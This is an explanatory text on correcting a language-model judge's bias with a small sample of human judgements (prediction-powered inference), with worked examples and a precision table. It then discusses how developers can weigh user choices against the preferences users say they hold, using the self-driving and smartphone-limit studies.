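Judgements by a language model cost very little, but they contain systematic errors that collecting more judgements cannot remove. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small sample of human judgements to measure those errors and subtract them.

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer her new chatbot to the old one. A model judge compares 10,000 pairs of answers and prefers the new chatbot in 62%. People and the judge then both assess another 500 pairs, drawn at random from the same source. On these, the judge prefers the new chatbot in 61% and people prefer it in 55%. The judge is therefore about 6 points too generous, and the corrected estimate is

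62% + (55% − 61%) = 56%

The judge's own figure has a margin of error of only 1 point, but that margin doesn't account for the judge's bias. If the judge and the people agree on 80% of the 500 pairs, the corrected estimate has a margin of 4.0 points, compared with 4.4 for the 500 human judgements alone. The gain is modest because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the small human sample, so even a million more model judgements would hardly reduce the margin.

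A refined version multiplies the judge's figures by a weight between 0 and 1, chosen to make the margin as small as possible. In the example, the best weight is about 0.58 and the margin falls to 3.5 points. The gain depends on how well the judge predicts individual human answers. The table assumes unlimited model judgements, and that people and the judge each pick the new chatbot half the time:

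| Judge agrees with people on | Human judgements alone that are as precise as 100 with the simple correction | The same, with the best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 65% of pairs | 71 | 110 |
| 75% | 100 | 133 |
| 80% | 125 | 156 |
| 90% | 250 | 278 |

Below 75% agreement, the simple correction is less precise than ignoring the judge. High agreement may be impossible on matters of taste. If annotators split 60 to 40 on every pair, even a judge that always chose the majority's preference would match an individual annotator only 60% of the time.

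The correction also depends on the quality of the human sample. If people judge only easy pairs, or only pairs in English, the developer learns the judge's bias only on those pairs. The developer should not tune the judge on the same 500 pairs, because the judge's errors would then look smaller than they are. An overall correction can hide errors that cancel out, such as rating long answers too high and short ones too low. The method treats the human answers as the truth, so it brings the estimate closer to what annotators said, even where they were careless or influenced by the wording.

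A developer can apply the same correction to the training penalty of a reward model, but a large network may lower that penalty by memorising the small human sample and giving those answers extreme scores. Where a person and the judge disagree, the correction keeps lowering the penalty, without limit, as the network moves the two answers' scores further apart in the person's favour. The correction is safer for measuring a win rate, or for fitting a model with a few coefficients, than for training a network with billions of weights.

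### When people regret what they do

The methods above treat a conflict between sources as error to model or remove. But people sometimes act in ways they say they regret, and then both sources may be accurate. In the accuracy and brevity example, users may pick the shorter answer when they are busy and later wish they had picked the more accurate one.

People may not want a machine to copy them either. Kaufmann and colleagues mention this as a weakness of learning from demonstrations and cite a study of self-driving cars by Chandrayee Basu and colleagues. Participants preferred a car that drove more cautiously than they did, although they thought they were choosing their own style. A system that learned only from their driving would have been too aggressive for them.

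When sources conflict in this way, a developer has to decide which one should guide the system on each question, because giving them equal weight doesn't resolve the conflict. Reported regret can't decide this on its own, since people can disown a choice without giving anything up, as with the angry posts on Twitter. But the developer can look for choices that people make before they face the temptation.

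Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song used such choices in a 2022 study of smartphone use. They let some participants set daily limits on their own future app use. The limits were optional, but participants who could set them used social media substantially less. From this and other parts of the experiment, the researchers estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. The estimate depends on their model, but the limits are a different kind of evidence from survey answers because they affected what participants could do later.

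A chatbot developer could offer similar settings, such as a limit on session length or an option to be told plainly about mistakes. If users who chose that option still give more thumbs-up to flattering answers, she could train on the setting and use the thumbs-up only to compare answers that are equally honest. She could also have each user try both versions for a week, in random order, and then ask which one they want to keep. They would have experience of both and would have to keep using the one they chose.
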